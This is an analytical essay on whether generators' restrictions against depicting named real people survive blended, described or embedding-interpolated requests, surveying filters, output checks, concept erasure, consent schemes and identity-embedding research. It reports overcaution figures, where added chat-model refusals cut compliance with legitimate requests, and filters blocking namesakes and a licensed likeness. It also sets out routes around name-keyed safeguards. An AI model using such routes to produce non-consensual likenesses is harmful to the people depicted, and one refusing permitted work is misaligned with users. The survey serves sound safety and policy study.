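# Do restrictions on depicting named people hold when users blend, mix or describe identities?

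## Restrictions on named people and the requests that test them

Many image, video and voice generators refuse some requests to depict or imitate particular real people. Some companies have barred every public figure, some bar only the people who opt out, and some allow a face only when its owner consents. The simplest rules are name-keyed, meaning that a person's name or known alias in the request triggers them. But a user can also ask for a face halfway between two actors, or describe a politician without giving a name. Whether restrictions hold against requests like these depends on where in the system a company has put them and on what counts as a likeness. Here, a likeness means a depiction or imitation by which someone could recognise a particular real person.

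### From a request to a picture

A text-to-image model learns from a very large collection of captioned pictures. If the captions name a person often enough, the model learns to associate the name with the face. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) acknowledged that 4o image generation, the image generator the company had just built into ChatGPT, could in many instances produce a picture of a public figure from a text prompt alone.

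An image generator first converts the words of a request into embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, often hundreds or thousands, that represents a word, a face or a voice, and similar things usually have embeddings that lie close together. A diffusion model, such as OpenAI's earlier generators DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3, starts with random noise. A network estimates what part of the picture is noise, removes a little, and repeats this many times, with the request's embeddings steering each step. An autoregressive model, such as 4o image generation, builds the picture piece by piece, predicting each piece from the request and the pieces before it.

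Cosine similarity is the usual way to compare two embeddings. It divides their dot product by the product of their lengths, so the score depends only on the angle between them. A score of 1 means they point in the same direction, and 0 means they are unrelated. In a toy example, one person's embedding is (1, 0) and another's is (0, 1), so their similarity is 0. Interpolation computes a point between the two. Mixing 60% of the first with 40% of the second gives (0.6, 0.4), which scores about 0.83 with the first person and 0.55 with the second. A mixture of two unrelated embeddings can therefore stay fairly close to both.

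Face-recognition software uses the same arithmetic. Its network, trained separately from any generator, turns photographs of faces into embeddings, placing those of the same person close together and those of different people far apart. The software then scores two photographs by comparing their embeddings and reports a match if the score exceeds a threshold set by the operator. The toy mixture would match both people at a threshold of 0.5 but only one at 0.7. In real cases, the generator first turns a blend of two text embeddings into a picture, which the recognition network then processes for scoring, so a blend weighted 60% toward one person may not keep that proportion in the score.

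### Where a restriction can sit

Between the user's words and the finished picture a company can step in at several points, and it has different information at each.

The simplest measure is a name list. Software compares the text of the request with stored names and aliases and blocks a match or, on some services, deletes the name and processes the rest. Because it matches only characters, it is triggered by the name of a private citizen who shares an actor's name, but not by a request that names nobody. A prompt classifier, which is a trained model that estimates whether a request breaks a policy, receives the same text but responds to its meaning, so a specific enough description may trigger it. OpenAI used both in Sora 2, its video generator of September 2025. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) lists prompt filters, blocklists and classifier thresholds among the parts that the company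 adjusted after outside testers had attacked the system.

In a chat product, the chat model can also refuse a request before calling the image generator. It has access to the conversation and general knowledge, so in principle it can work out whom a nameless description fits. OpenAI tested the effect of these refusals in 4o image generation, using thousands of adversarial conversations from human testers. The prompt and output filters alone avoided a policy violation 95.5% of the time, and adding the chat model's refusals raised this by 1.6 points to 97.1%. However, the system's score for complying with legitimate requests fell by 8.5 points, from 94.1% to 85.6%. These figures combine all policy areas, including violence and sexual content, so they are weak evidence about likeness in particular.

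In concept erasure, developers alter the generator's weights, the learned numbers that determine its output, so that the model no longer produces a chosen concept, such as one person's face. An erased model does not check or refuse requests. If the erasure works, it generates an image of someone else. Unlike a filter, the change stays with the model when a developer publishes the weights for anyone to download.

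An output check runs on the finished image, video or audio before the user receives it. The wording of the request no longer matters much at this stage, but the check has to identify whose face appears, which requires either reference pictures of the people it protects or a model that can already recognize their faces. YouTube uses reference pictures, though it checks uploaded videos rather than a generator's output. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI puts more guardrails on celebrity likenesses after Cranston leads pushback*, creators who want YouTube to look for their faces submit a government ID and a short video selfie. OpenAI instead uses a multimodal reasoning model, which takes in both text and pictures, to judge whether the output breaks its content policies. Its cards for Sora 2 and the two latest versions of ChatGPT Images don't describe comparing outputs with stored faces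 of protected people.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) shows how far these layers overlap. The company generated 3,112 images from prompts it designed to produce forbidden content, and an automated grader judged that 685 of them broke policy. The image-level check flagged 87.3% of these, and the prompt-level check flagged 77.2%. At least one check flagged 96.1%, and both missed the other 27 images. In the slower "thinking" mode, the model produced far fewer images that broke policy, but the prompt-level check flagged under half of them, and the two checks together flagged 87.5%.

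These tests, too, cover all policy areas at once. In OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, which covers the successor model, the category nearest to likeness combines fabricated or compromising depictions of real people with religious figures, jailbreak attempts and other miscellaneous content. For the main version of the model, 1.64% of the test prompts in that category produced an unsafe image that the safeguards would have let through. Neither card gives a separate rate for likeness.

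Consent and opt-out schemes determine whom the other layers protect. An opt-out list adds the people who ask for protection, while an opt-in rule protects everyone except those who have agreed to appear. Neither scheme detects protected people in requests or images, so the company still has to enforce it by name, by face or by both. OpenAI offered public figures an opt-out in 2025, but its passage on the subject did not specify which method it would use. A list enforced only by name would not block a request that describes a listed person without naming them.

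### How OpenAI's and Meta's rules changed

OpenAI loosened its rules for still images on March 25, 2025, when it released 4o image generation. It had previously tried to stop DALL·E from depicting any public figure. It now allowed pictures of adult public figures, who could opt out, and focused on restricting particular kinds of content, such as erotic or hateful images and photorealistic pictures of public figures who are minors. Joanne Jang, OpenAI's lead on model behaviour, explained in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025) that the company did not want to be the arbiter of who is "important enough", so it would let anyone its models can depict decide for themselves. This reasoning has some merit, since any definition of a public figure will leave people out, but an opt-out puts the work on the person depicted. Within days, BGR complained in *ChatGPT celebrity deepfakes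 are going viral* (2025) that OpenAI had not explained where or how to sign up.

OpenAI began with the opposite default for video. When it launched Sora 2 on September 30, 2025, it blocked text requests for public figures and, more broadly, videos of any real person who had not consented. Users gave consent through a feature first called cameos and later characters, which captured their own appearance and voice. According to OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025), only that user decided who could use the character, and they could withdraw access at any time and view and delete any video containing it, including other people's drafts.

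The opt-in rule failed almost immediately. TheWrap's *OpenAI Works With SAG-AFTRA, Agencies on Sora 2 Guardrails* reported that users of the invite-only release had generated footage of the actor Bryan Cranston, who took the matter to the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. It is unclear from the article whether those users had typed Cranston's name, so the case is good evidence that a restriction failed but does little to show which layer failed. OpenAI expressed regret for what it called unintentional generations and announced stronger guardrails for people who had not opted in, in a joint statement of October 20, 2025, reproduced in Geek Therapy's *SAG-AFTRA, OpenAI, Bryan Cranston Collaborate to Ensure Voice and Likeness Protections* (2025).

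Sora required living people to opt in to being depicted, but left the estates of historical figures to opt out. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *OpenAI pauses AI-generated deepfakes of Martin Luther King Jr. on Sora 2*, reported that OpenAI had paused depictions of King after his daughter Bernice King objected to them. The company said that there were free speech interests in depicting historical figures, but that estates and authorised representatives could ask it not to use a likeness. Quiroz-Gutierrez pointed out that it was not clear how OpenAI would tell who counted as a public or historical figure, which is more or less the question Jang had hoped to avoid.

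In March 2026, OpenAI relaxed its rule on photographs. Under its *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), users could make videos from pictures of family and friends after attesting that the people in them had consented. An attestation is only the user's word, and OpenAI applied stricter content filters to these videos than to characters. Owners of characters could also turn on a setting that limited major changes to their appearance and kept their identity broadly consistent. This setting is relevant to blends because someone may agree to appear in a video without agreeing to have their face blended with another person's. The Sora product closed on April 26, 2026.

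Meta went through the same argument much faster. On July 7, 2026 it released Muse Image, an image generator inside its Meta AI assistant, with a feature that let users mention a public Instagram account and put that person into a picture. The account name thus gave users access to a person's likeness, the reverse of a name-based restriction. Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* reported that the feature covered any adult's public account unless the owner opted out, and that Meta did not notify people when someone used their likeness. Meta pointed to its protections against violent, sexual or defamatory images of real people, but these limit content and do not block a harmless picture that the person doesn't want. SAG-AFTRA told its members to opt out, and the talent agency CAA demanded documented consent. On July 10 Meta withdrew the feature and conceded in an update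 to *Introducing Muse Image* (2026) that it had "missed the mark". It withdrew only account mentions, and the same announcement still advertises the model's ability to blend several reference pictures.

It is unclear whether OpenAI still applies its 2025 opt-out list to still images, because neither its card for ChatGPT Images 2.0 nor the one for Images 2.5, released on September 8, 2026, mentions the list. Pictures of politicians evidently still get through. According to NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026), the company's new generator produced images that spread false claims about candidates in the US midterm elections in 80% of cases. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, forbid using someone's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". This rule applies to users and is not a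 means of detecting violations. It does not depend on a name, so it could cover a description or a blend, but it probably does not cover a picture that nobody would take for real.

### Three kinds of request

Interpolating embeddings is the most literal way to mix two people. The user computes a point between the embeddings for two identities and passes it directly to the generator. This requires access to the model's internals, which people have when they run downloaded weights on their own computers but not in an ordinary chat product. Someone with that access can usually also leave out the filters.

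Users need no such access to mix named people in words. They ask for one person who combines two or more others. The prompt contains the names, so a restriction based on a list of names should trigger if any of them is on the list. If it doesn't, the model might produce an average of the faces, one person with a few of another's features, or separate people side by side. There seems to be no published test of how often commercial generators accept such requests or how recognisable the results are, so most conclusions about them are inferred from related evidence.

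The remaining kind of request describes a single person without naming them, for instance by office, appearance or a well-known role. A name list has no name to match in such a request, but what the model has learned about the person's face is unchanged.

Users can also supply a face without naming or describing the person, because Muse Image and ChatGPT both accept reference pictures. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) advertises that the new model is better at preserving the subjects of such pictures.

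What each layer has to work with follows from its position in the system:

| Layer | Interpolated embeddings | Named people mixed in words | Description without a name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name list | No text to compare | The names are present | No name to find |
| Prompt classifier or chat model's refusal | Usually absent | Names, plus the wish to combine them | Has to infer whom the user means |
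| Concept erasure | Applies if the user runs the erased model | May cover one person and not the other | Depends on whether the erasure reaches past the name |
| Output check | Absent unless the user keeps it | A face that may partly resemble two people | An ordinary likeness, if the model drew one |
| Consent or opt-out | No company in a position to enforce it | Unclear whose consent the blend needs | Helps only if the system identifies the person |

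### Trigger, likeness, recognition

People who disagree about whether a restriction "holds" are often answering different questions. They may be asking whether the restriction triggers, whether the model produces a likeness, or whether anyone would recognise that likeness.

These questions can have different answers for the same request. A filter can block a request that would have produced an image of a stranger, as with the actor's namesake. A request can also get past every filter and produce a generic face, so the filter fails but nobody's likeness appears. Recognition also depends on the viewer. A sister may recognize someone in a picture when the public would not, and face-recognition software may report a match that the person's friends find unconvincing, or miss one that they find obvious.

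The refusal rate is the share of requests that a system blocks. The occurrence rate is the share of all requests, including blocked ones, that yield a recognisable protected person, character or logo. A system can have a lower refusal rate than another and still have a lower occurrence rate. Suppose one generator blocks 40 of 100 requests and draws a recognisable person in half of the remaining 60. Its refusal rate is 40% and its occurrence rate is 30%. Suppose another blocks nothing but can draw few recognisable faces, and produces a recognisable person for 10 of 100 requests. Its refusal rate is 0% and its occurrence rate is 10%, a third of the first generator's.

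## Four answers to whether the restrictions hold

The four main answers to whether restrictions on named people hold concern, in turn, what triggers the restriction, the finished picture, what the model can draw, and the restriction's purpose. The pattern argument is that a restriction triggered by a name cannot hold, because using the name is only one way to get a picture of someone's face. The output-check argument is that a layered system can hold, because a check on the finished picture works however the user asked for it. The removal argument is that developers should take the person out of the model so that no request can produce the likeness. The composite argument is that a system has not failed when it produces a true blend, because the blend resembles nobody in particular.

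One author comes close to making the pattern argument, and one research field explicitly aims at removal. The other two answers are reconstructed from what companies and privacy researchers have built.

### The name as one route among several

The strongest version of the pattern argument goes like this:

1. A model that learns from many captioned pictures of a person associates the face with whatever else recurs in those pictures and captions, such as hair, clothes and period, as well as with the name.
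2. Some combinations of these features belong almost entirely to one person.
3. A request for such a combination therefore steers the model towards roughly the same face as the name would.
4. A name-keyed restriction responds only to the name.
5. So it cannot keep the model from producing the face.

Fraser (2026), in *Morphological Addressing of Identity Basins in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, argues for the first three steps. Fraser compares a concept in a model to a pile of sediment, to which each training picture adds a few associations. Different people's piles overlap, and a person is the place where enough of the right features meet. Fraser writes that "the model has learned the pattern, not the name". Fraser mentions that commercial models often filter celebrity names but doesn't argue at length that such filters must fail, so the last two steps are an inference from the rest.

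The argument depends most on premise 2. Fraser tested one open model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, and one person, Marilyn Monroe, whose face is about as distinctive and widely reproduced as any. Fraser suggests, without testing it, that descriptions would give only approximate matches for people with fewer pictures. A character actor or a regional politician may have no set of features that singles them out. Using their name might then be the only practical way to depict them, and a name list would prevent most attempts. A few icons are enough to show that name-keyed restrictions sometimes fail, but showing that they cannot hold for the people a company wants to protect requires premise 2 to be true of most of those people.

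The argument applies to descriptions and to blends made by interpolating embeddings, but it does not show that a name list would fail when a user asks in words for a mixture of two named actors.

Restrictions that respond to names can also block requests they aren't meant to cover. A developer complained on Google's forum, in *Imagen 3 filter sensitivity*, that Google's image generator had refused a close-up of a man called John Smith. The complaint includes the error code that Google Cloud lists for celebrities in prompts. One complaint doesn't establish that the name caused the refusal, but this is the sort of mistake to expect from such restrictions.

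### Checking the finished picture

The output-check argument can accept everything in the pattern argument and still reach a more optimistic conclusion:

1. On a hosted service, every picture passes through the company's systems before the user receives it.
2. A likeness is recognisable by definition, so a picture that contains one also contains something for a check to recognise.
3. A good enough check can therefore catch the likeness without any information about how the user asked for it.
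4. Earlier layers stop many of the requests, so the output check has to deal only with the rest.

The second premise makes this a serious argument. If a face is altered so much that nobody could recognise it, the check will miss it, but the image is no longer a likeness. So if the check recognised faces exactly as well as people do, its misses wouldn't matter.

OpenAI's and Google's designs fit this argument, though neither company states it in this form or says that its checks cover blends. OpenAI says that in ChatGPT Images 2.5, a language model first judges the request, and a multimodal model checks both everything that goes into the generator and the finished image. For Sora, OpenAI described checks on several frames of each video and on transcripts of its speech. According to the Sora 2 card, OpenAI also ran safety models on written descriptions of the generated scene. Checking several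 frames presumably helps detect a person's likeness, since a face turned away in one frame may be in full view in another.

Google is more explicit about famous people. Google Cloud documents a "Celebrity" filter for photorealistic representations, with one code for the prompt and another for the output image. The filter presumably doesn't cover cartoons. The same documentation lists a cruder filter, which blocks any output image containing a person or face if the request's settings don't allow people. This filter doesn't need to identify anyone, so it should block a blend of two film stars as readily as a photorealistic portrait of either. But it also blocks every legitimate picture of a person, so it can only be a setting and not a general solution.

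After a check, a system can also edit the picture instead of refusing the request. *Do Concept Replacement Techniques Really Erase Unacceptable Concepts?* (2025) proposes AntiMirror, a tool that extracts the faces from a finished picture and edits a face only if it identifies a celebrity. *ReVision* (2026) describes a similar method, "identity neutralization", which removes the features that make someone recognisable but keeps the broad kind of subject the user wanted. A user who asked for a particular actor would then get a different person of the same general type.

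The difficulty is in the third premise. A blend may resemble someone closely enough for a fan to notice but not closely enough for software to detect. The company could make the check more sensitive, but past some point it would start blocking strangers who happen to look like celebrities. The first premise also fails completely for downloaded models. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* that users could easily turn off the explicit-image filter in the first version of Stable Diffusion because the code and weights were public.

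### Removing the person

Gandikota and colleagues drew the obvious conclusion from that episode, which was to change the model instead of guarding it. Applied to people, the argument is:

1. A filter leaves the model able to draw the person, so anyone who evades or disables the filter gets the likeness.
2. Developers can alter the weights so that the model no longer draws that person.
3. It then makes no difference whether a user types the name, describes the face or supplies an embedding.
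4. The alteration stays with the weights when someone copies them.

Gandikota and colleagues aimed to make a picture less probable the more strongly the original model associates it with the unwanted concept. They hoped to produce weights that were safe to distribute, but they erased artistic styles, objects and nudity, not people. In *SUGAR*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) apply the same aim to individuals, citing consent and the right to be forgotten, which is a person's right to have an organisation delete their personal data. Their method is for models that reconstruct a face from a photograph, so it doesn't directly address text requests.

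*TEA* (Farashah, Shi and colleagues, 2026) formally defines successful erasure. It starts with the set of requests that make the original model draw a concept. The altered model's "concept risk" is the probability that a request from this set still produces a picture showing the concept. A successful erasure brings this risk close to zero without changing how the model handles unrelated requests. These two requirements conflict, because a stronger edit also changes unrelated pictures, while a more careful one lets some requests still produce the concept.

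In principle, this definition covers the pattern argument, because a description without a name belongs to the set if the original model would have produced the person's face from it. It works less well for blends, because it relies on a yes-or-no test of whether a picture shows the concept, and it is unclear how to apply that test to a face that is 60% one actor and 40% another. If the blend counts as a picture of the first actor, erasing that actor means altering many faces that are not the actor's, which makes the second requirement harder to meet. If it doesn't count, the erased actor's face can still contribute to blends.

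"Removal" may also not be the right word for what developers do. Gandikota and colleagues offered two variants of their method. One retrains only the cross-attention layers, through which the words of a prompt affect the picture. They recommended it for artists because it suppresses a style when the artist's name is in the prompt and leaves other styles mostly alone. The other retrains the remaining layers and suppresses the concept whether or not the prompt mentions it. The cross-attention variant is close to a name-keyed restriction inside the weights, so the pattern argument applies to it almost unchanged.

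In the later paper *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) make a different distinction, between making the model less likely to generate a concept and interfering with the internal process that guides the model toward it. In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) warn that a concept's absence from a model's outputs does not show that the model has lost it, though none of the concepts they tested were people.

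Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) raise the deepest objection in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*. They argue that even retraining a model from scratch without the unwanted data guarantees nothing about its outputs, because a generative model can produce things that were not in its data. In their example, a developer could remove every copyrighted image of Spiderman and still end up with a model that can draw something very like him. Faces seem even harder. A model that can draw any plausible human face can, in principle, draw someone who was not in its training data if the request is detailed enough. So the second premise is probably too strong. A more realistic aim would be to make a celebrity's face as hard to obtain as a stranger's.

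### Averages and nobody in particular

The composite argument differs from the other three in denying that there is always a problem to solve:

1. A restriction on likeness exists to protect particular people from recognisable depiction.
2. In an even blend, no feature is exactly that of any one source.
3. So no viewer can attribute the face to a particular person.
4. A system that returns such a blend has therefore done nothing that the restriction was meant to prevent, even if the user typed two protected names.

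The idea is much older than image generators. The Victorian scientist Francis Galton combined photographs of several people into one portrait. He wrote in *Composite Portraits* that the result "represents no man in particular" but has the average features of the group, and that nobody would doubt at first glance that it showed a living person.

Newton, Sweeney and Malin later used averaging to provide a formal privacy guarantee. Their paper, *Preserving Privacy by De-Identifying Facial Images*, introduced k-Same, a method for releasing photographs of people without revealing who they are. *Towards Real-World Face De-Identification* explains that, for each face in a collection, the method averages the k closest faces and puts k copies of the average into the released set. Every released face then relates equally to at least k people, so software that tries to link it to the right original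 can succeed at most one time in k. That limit is 10% when k is 10, but 50% for a blend of two people, which is not much protection.

A larger k would not fully fix the argument either, because the guarantee limits how well software can tell which of the k people a picture came from, not how much the picture looks like them. An average that strongly resembled all ten of its sources would satisfy the guarantee, since software would still have to guess among the ten. That ambiguity helps someone who wants to stay anonymous in a data set, but an actor may still object to appearing in an advertisement even if the picture also resembles nine other people.

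Galton supplied a counterexample to the third premise. A caption from his 1883 book, reproduced in Luminous-Lint's *Composite portrait*, describes a composite of three people in which no feature seemed identical to that of any one of them, yet "it contains a resemblance to all". So the second premise can be true while the third is false. The composite argument works only if the resemblance is too weak for recognition, which may depend on how many people are blended, in what proportions, and how well the viewer knows them.

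### Where the answers conflict

The pattern and output-check arguments are compatible, and OpenAI and Google seem to accept a mild form of the first. They would have little reason to check images for a person's face if they thought only a name could produce it. The arguments conflict only when someone extends the pattern argument to every kind of filter. Farashah and colleagues come close to this when they write that paraphrases and deliberate attacks easily get past both keyword lists and image classifiers, and that neither filter addresses the root cause. Whether this is true of classifiers has to be tested, because a paraphrase changes the words of a request, but the classifier still checks whatever face results.

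Output checks and removal conflict for a more practical reason. Bogen and colleagues observe that a filter has to contain some information about what it blocks, so a company that had deleted everything it held about a person could no longer recognise that person's face. YouTube's scheme for creators, for example, requires people to provide an image of their face before a face check can protect them. A company could erase the person from the generator and keep a reference picture for the checker. That may satisfy an actor who wants no imitations, but not someone who wants the company to delete everything it holds about them.

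The composite argument fits well with some output checks. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), a benchmark for image guardrails, includes a rule against celebrity faces that applies only if a face is recognisable enough to attribute to a specific person. Under such a rule, a check should pass a true composite. Some removal methods also depend on the composite argument. According to Nguyen and colleagues, an earlier method called GUIDE replaces each erased person with an average face, in effect treating the average as nobody. They object that an observer could infer from the average face that the developer had erased someone, and their own method gives each erased person a different substitute.

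If a person is a combination of features, as the pattern argument holds, a blend of two people might be a new combination that belongs to neither. But a few very distinctive features might be enough to bring the model back to one of them. Fraser reports sharp boundaries between identities, which would make the second outcome more likely if they are general.

Much of the disagreement therefore comes down to questions of fact, and each argument has a result that would count against it:

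| Question | Finding | Argument it would count against |
|---|---|---|
| For how many people does a request without a name produce a likeness? | Only for a few icons, with generic faces for everyone else | Pattern |
| Can a check recognise partial likenesses and still let strangers' faces through? | People recognise faces that the check passes, at any setting that spares strangers | Output check |
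| Does an erased person stay away when users describe or blend them? | The face returns, or it stays away only because similar-looking people have changed too | Removal |
| Does an even blend hide its sources? | Viewers or software regularly pick out the people in it | Composite |
| Do generators return an even blend when a user asks for one? | They mostly draw one of the two people | Composite, in practice if not in principle |

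### What the facts cannot settle

Suppose a user asks for a mixture of two actors who have both opted out, and the generator returns a face that most people can't place but that one actor's fans recognise around the eyes. Whether the restriction held depends on the standard used. It failed by the standard of the trigger, because both names were in the request. If the standard is the result, the answer depends on whose recognition counts. The rule in *PolicyShiftGuard* requires that a face be attributable to a specific person but doesn't specify who must be able to attribute it. Counting the fans would protect the actor better, but it would also lead to more refusals for people who only wanted an invented face.

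The answer also depends on whether the restriction is meant to keep certain faces out of pictures entirely or only when the person hasn't given permission. In *Licensed celebrity likeness blocked by "prominent individuals" filter*, a post on another Google forum, a developer complained that the filter had blocked a service built around an artist who had signed a licence. If the account is accurate, the filter correctly identified a prominent person, but blocking the service was a mistake if the restriction is only meant to prevent use without consent. A face doesn't show whether the person has agreed to its use, so even a perfect output check would need a separate record of permissions.

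The composite argument is also most open to attack on consent, because its first premise assumes that recognisable depiction is the thing to prevent. *Deepfakes at Face Value* (Kirkpatrick, 2026) argues instead that a deepfake wrongs its subject by using their biometric identity, such as their face or voice, as raw material without their authority, even if nobody ever sees the result. Kirkpatrick claims no general right against resemblance, and so allows a hobbyist to paint a realistic portrait of a celebrity from a photograph. A user who feeds two people's faces into a generator has arguably used both as raw material, however little the blend looks like either. But Kirkpatrick also grounds the wrong in a person's interest in being the sole author of any actions attributed to them, and nobody would attribute the actions of an unrecognisable face to anyone. These two considerations agree in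 Kirkpatrick's examples, which each concern a single person's image, but they can conflict when faces are blended.

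## Whether a model stores identities in a space where they can be mixed

The arguments that a name is only one way to generate a person's face and that an even blend depicts nobody both depend on how a generator represents people. Researchers have studied this in open models, whose weights anyone can download and inspect. They have shown that a model can generate a convincing human face from a point between its representations of two famous names, and that moving the point can change the face gradually. But they have mostly not measured whether the new face resembles either person.

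### Averaging two names

To turn a prompt into embeddings, a generator's text encoder first splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a stored embedding for each. In early versions of Stable Diffusion, each of these has 768 numbers. Yuan, Cun and colleagues (2023), in *Inserting Anybody in Diffusion Models via Celeb Basis*, picked two celebrities' names at random and combined their embeddings:

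v = λv₁ + (1 − λ)v₂, where 0 < λ < 1

Here v₁ and v₂ are the embeddings of the two names, and λ is the first name's share, so λ = 0.6 gives a 60:40 mixture. The model drew a human face from the mixture, though it could easily have drawn an object or an incoherent image, since the mixture corresponds to no word in its vocabulary. It could also place the invented person in scenes and alongside real celebrities.

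The evidence for this is one figure with a few examples. Yuan and colleagues used face-recognition software for other comparisons in the paper, but they did not measure how closely these faces resembled either celebrity. Their result supports the claim that points between two names also represent people, but it does not show whether a midpoint face is a likeness of both celebrities, one or neither.

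Their main aim was to add a new person to the model from a single photograph. If mixtures of celebrities are people, they reasoned, then a new person might be expressible as a mixture of celebrities. They built the system in four steps:

1. They collected about 1,500 celebrity names from Wikipedia.
2. They had Stable Diffusion draw each celebrity alone, playing a guitar and talking with Barack Obama, and kept the 691 names that gave the right face and worked in these scenes.
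3. They took the first two token embeddings of each name, which they compare to a first name and a surname, and calculated the average embedding at each of the two positions.
4. They ran principal component analysis at each position. This technique finds the directions along which the names differ most, and they kept the top 512.

A new person then consists of two embeddings, one for each position k:

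vₖ = cₖ + αₖ,₁bₖ,₁ + αₖ,₂bₖ,₂ + … + αₖ,₅₁₂bₖ,₅₁₂

In this formula, cₖ is the average name, each b is one of the 512 directions, and each α is a coefficient that sets how far to move along that direction. Each person is represented by 1,024 numbers, 512 coefficients for each of two positions. A face-recognition network turns the photograph into an embedding, and a small trained layer converts the embedding into the coefficients. Training takes about three minutes and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

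In tests on synthetic faces, the method scored 0.2072 for identity, the similarity between the generated face and the original as measured by recognition software. The software detected a face in 84.78% of the pictures. DreamBooth, an older method that retrains the whole image network, scored 0.0512 and 54.76%. Textual Inversion, also older, scored higher on both measures, at 0.2958 and 92.86%, but it tended to reproduce the photograph without following the rest of the prompt. All these scores are for new people inserted from a photograph, so they don't show how closely a blend of two celebrities would resemble them.

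The celebrities may serve mainly as a convenient coordinate system, because 512 directions out of a possible 768 reach a large part of the space whatever names they came from. The formula therefore doesn't necessarily mean that everyone is a mixture of celebrities. The names did make some difference, since the share of pictures with a detectable face fell from 81.05% to 69.28% when Yuan and colleagues used 350 of them. They also warned, without testing it, that their method might undermine concept erasure. This is plausible, because someone could rebuild an erased person from a photograph and the directions that other people's names provide.

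Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *MagicNaming*, used a larger scale and a newer model, Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL). They gathered about 810,000 photographs of 42,000 celebrities and took the text encoder's output embeddings for their names. When they inserted one of these embeddings into an unrelated prompt, the image showed that person's face and the rest of the scene stayed as the prompt described. They then trained a network to predict a name embedding from a photograph, so that a private person could have a "name" in the model too.

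Zhao and colleagues claim that every point in this "name space" corresponds to a person. They report that interpolating between two points creates a fictional character whose appearance depends on the ratio and stays the same from one picture to the next. Yuan and colleagues had not shown this consistency, without which a model could draw a different stranger each time. The evidence for blends is again a set of examples, with no measure of resemblance to the sources. Zhao and colleagues do report a consistency score, but it is for people inserted from photographs. They describe the test as pairing each picture with a random one from a set covering 20 people, so it is hard to know what the score measures.

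Before passing a name embedding to the generator, they multiply its difference from the average of all 42,000 names by five, then rescale the result to a fixed size. The midpoint of two embeddings usually lies closer to the average than they do. If the two differ from the average by the same amount in unrelated directions, their midpoint is only about 0.71 times as far away, which should make the face more generic. Multiplying the difference after mixing would counteract this. How recognisable a blend is may therefore depend on the multiplier chosen by whoever runs the model, as well as on the two people.

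### Whose faces the model has learned

A model can blend two people's faces only if it has learned them. Yuan and colleagues discarded more than half of their celebrity names because Stable Diffusion did not draw the right person or could not place that person in a scene. For instance, its pictures of the actor and director Stephen Chow looked little like him.

In *NAMESAKES*, Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) measured how far this problem extends, using 1,269 public figures from English Wikipedia, ranging from film stars to people whose pages hardly anyone visits. Two versions of SDXL and two of Flux, a newer model, each generated four pictures for every name. The researchers then used face-recognition software to compare the pictures with the person's Wikipedia photograph. A high similarity score suggests that the model has memorised the face, and a low score suggests that it has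 invented one.

More famous people tended to get higher scores. The correlation between similarity and the logarithm of a person's Wikipedia page views ranged from 0.36 to 0.53 across the four models, so page views account for roughly 13% to 28% of the variation. They are therefore a rough guide at best to which people a model can draw. The number of captioned photographs of the person in the training data probably matters more directly, but outsiders usually can't check it.

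For each real name, Alper and colleagues also created a similar one by replacing each part with the most similarly spelled name that began with the same letter, so Jodie Foster became Jolie Fuster. The altered names usually gave generic faces, probably because there is no large set of photographs captioned "Jolie Fuster" from which a model could learn to tie that name to one face. The model still draws a plausible person, based on what the name suggests about sex, age and ethnicity.

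Alper and colleagues looked for two signs that a face was invented. The first is that the face changes from picture to picture, which they measured as dispersion, the average squared distance of the four face embeddings from their mean. Dispersion is 0 if all four embeddings are identical and 0.75 if they are completely unrelated. Altered names averaged 0.58 in the basic version of SDXL, which corresponds to a cosine similarity of only about 0.23 between two faces generated for the same name. The second sign is that the average face for an unfamiliar name closely resembles the average face for some other name, because names with similar associations produce similar faces.

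Using both signs, a simple classifier could tell real names from altered ones without any reference photographs. It was right 90% of the time for the more famous half of the people on the basic version of SDXL. For the least famous tenth, it did about as well as guessing on all four models. The models therefore process an obscure public figure's name in almost the same way as a made-up one. Mixing two such names would probably combine two stereotypes and include no real person's face.

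This result concerns names with similar spellings, which aren't necessarily close together in the model's space. Changing a letter can make the encoder split a name into different tokens with quite different embeddings. So the generic face generated for "Jolie Fuster" doesn't show that Jodie Foster's face would disappear with a small move away from it in that space, such as a 90:10 blend.

The models also differ considerably, and a newer, more capable one doesn't necessarily draw celebrities better. For the actress Casey Wilson, both SDXL versions scored above 0.37, while both Flux versions scored below 0.07 and drew people who didn't look like her. Alper and colleagues mention informal speculation that Flux's developer rewrote captions or removed personal names before training.

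The software's scores are an imperfect substitute for human judgement. In a study of 100 celebrities, the scores correlated with people's ratings of similarity at 0.56 overall. The correlation was 0.74 for white celebrities and 0.72 for Hispanic or Latino ones, but only 0.44 for Black celebrities and 0.36 for Asian ones.

A model that has learned a person's name well may also be able to depict that person without it. Fraser tried to show this with Marilyn Monroe. Fraser counted 9 of the 111 pictures (8%) that Stable Diffusion 1.5 made from descriptions alone as close to Monroe. Fraser then retrained the model over further rounds on a selection of its own pictures, and the share rose to about 70% before falling to 53%. The 8% figure is more relevant to someone who can only type a description, but it comes from one set of descriptions and an old model.

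Even that figure depends on Fraser's own judgement of what counted as a hit. Fraser used face-recognition software only to compare the generated faces with one another, so a high score means that the model keeps drawing the same face, which might not be Monroe's. In one set of 15 pictures, the average similarity was 0.447, but the pictures came from three random starting points and some were practically identical, which raises the average. Fraser also noticed that the early rounds kept producing another woman who fitted some of the description, so a list of features can lead to someone else even when the target is one of the most photographed faces of the last century.

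### Directions, shared features and borders between people

Interpretability research, which studies what the numbers inside a model represent, has found a good deal of common structure in how models represent different people. Without that structure, there would be little reason to expect a midpoint between two people's representations to represent a person.

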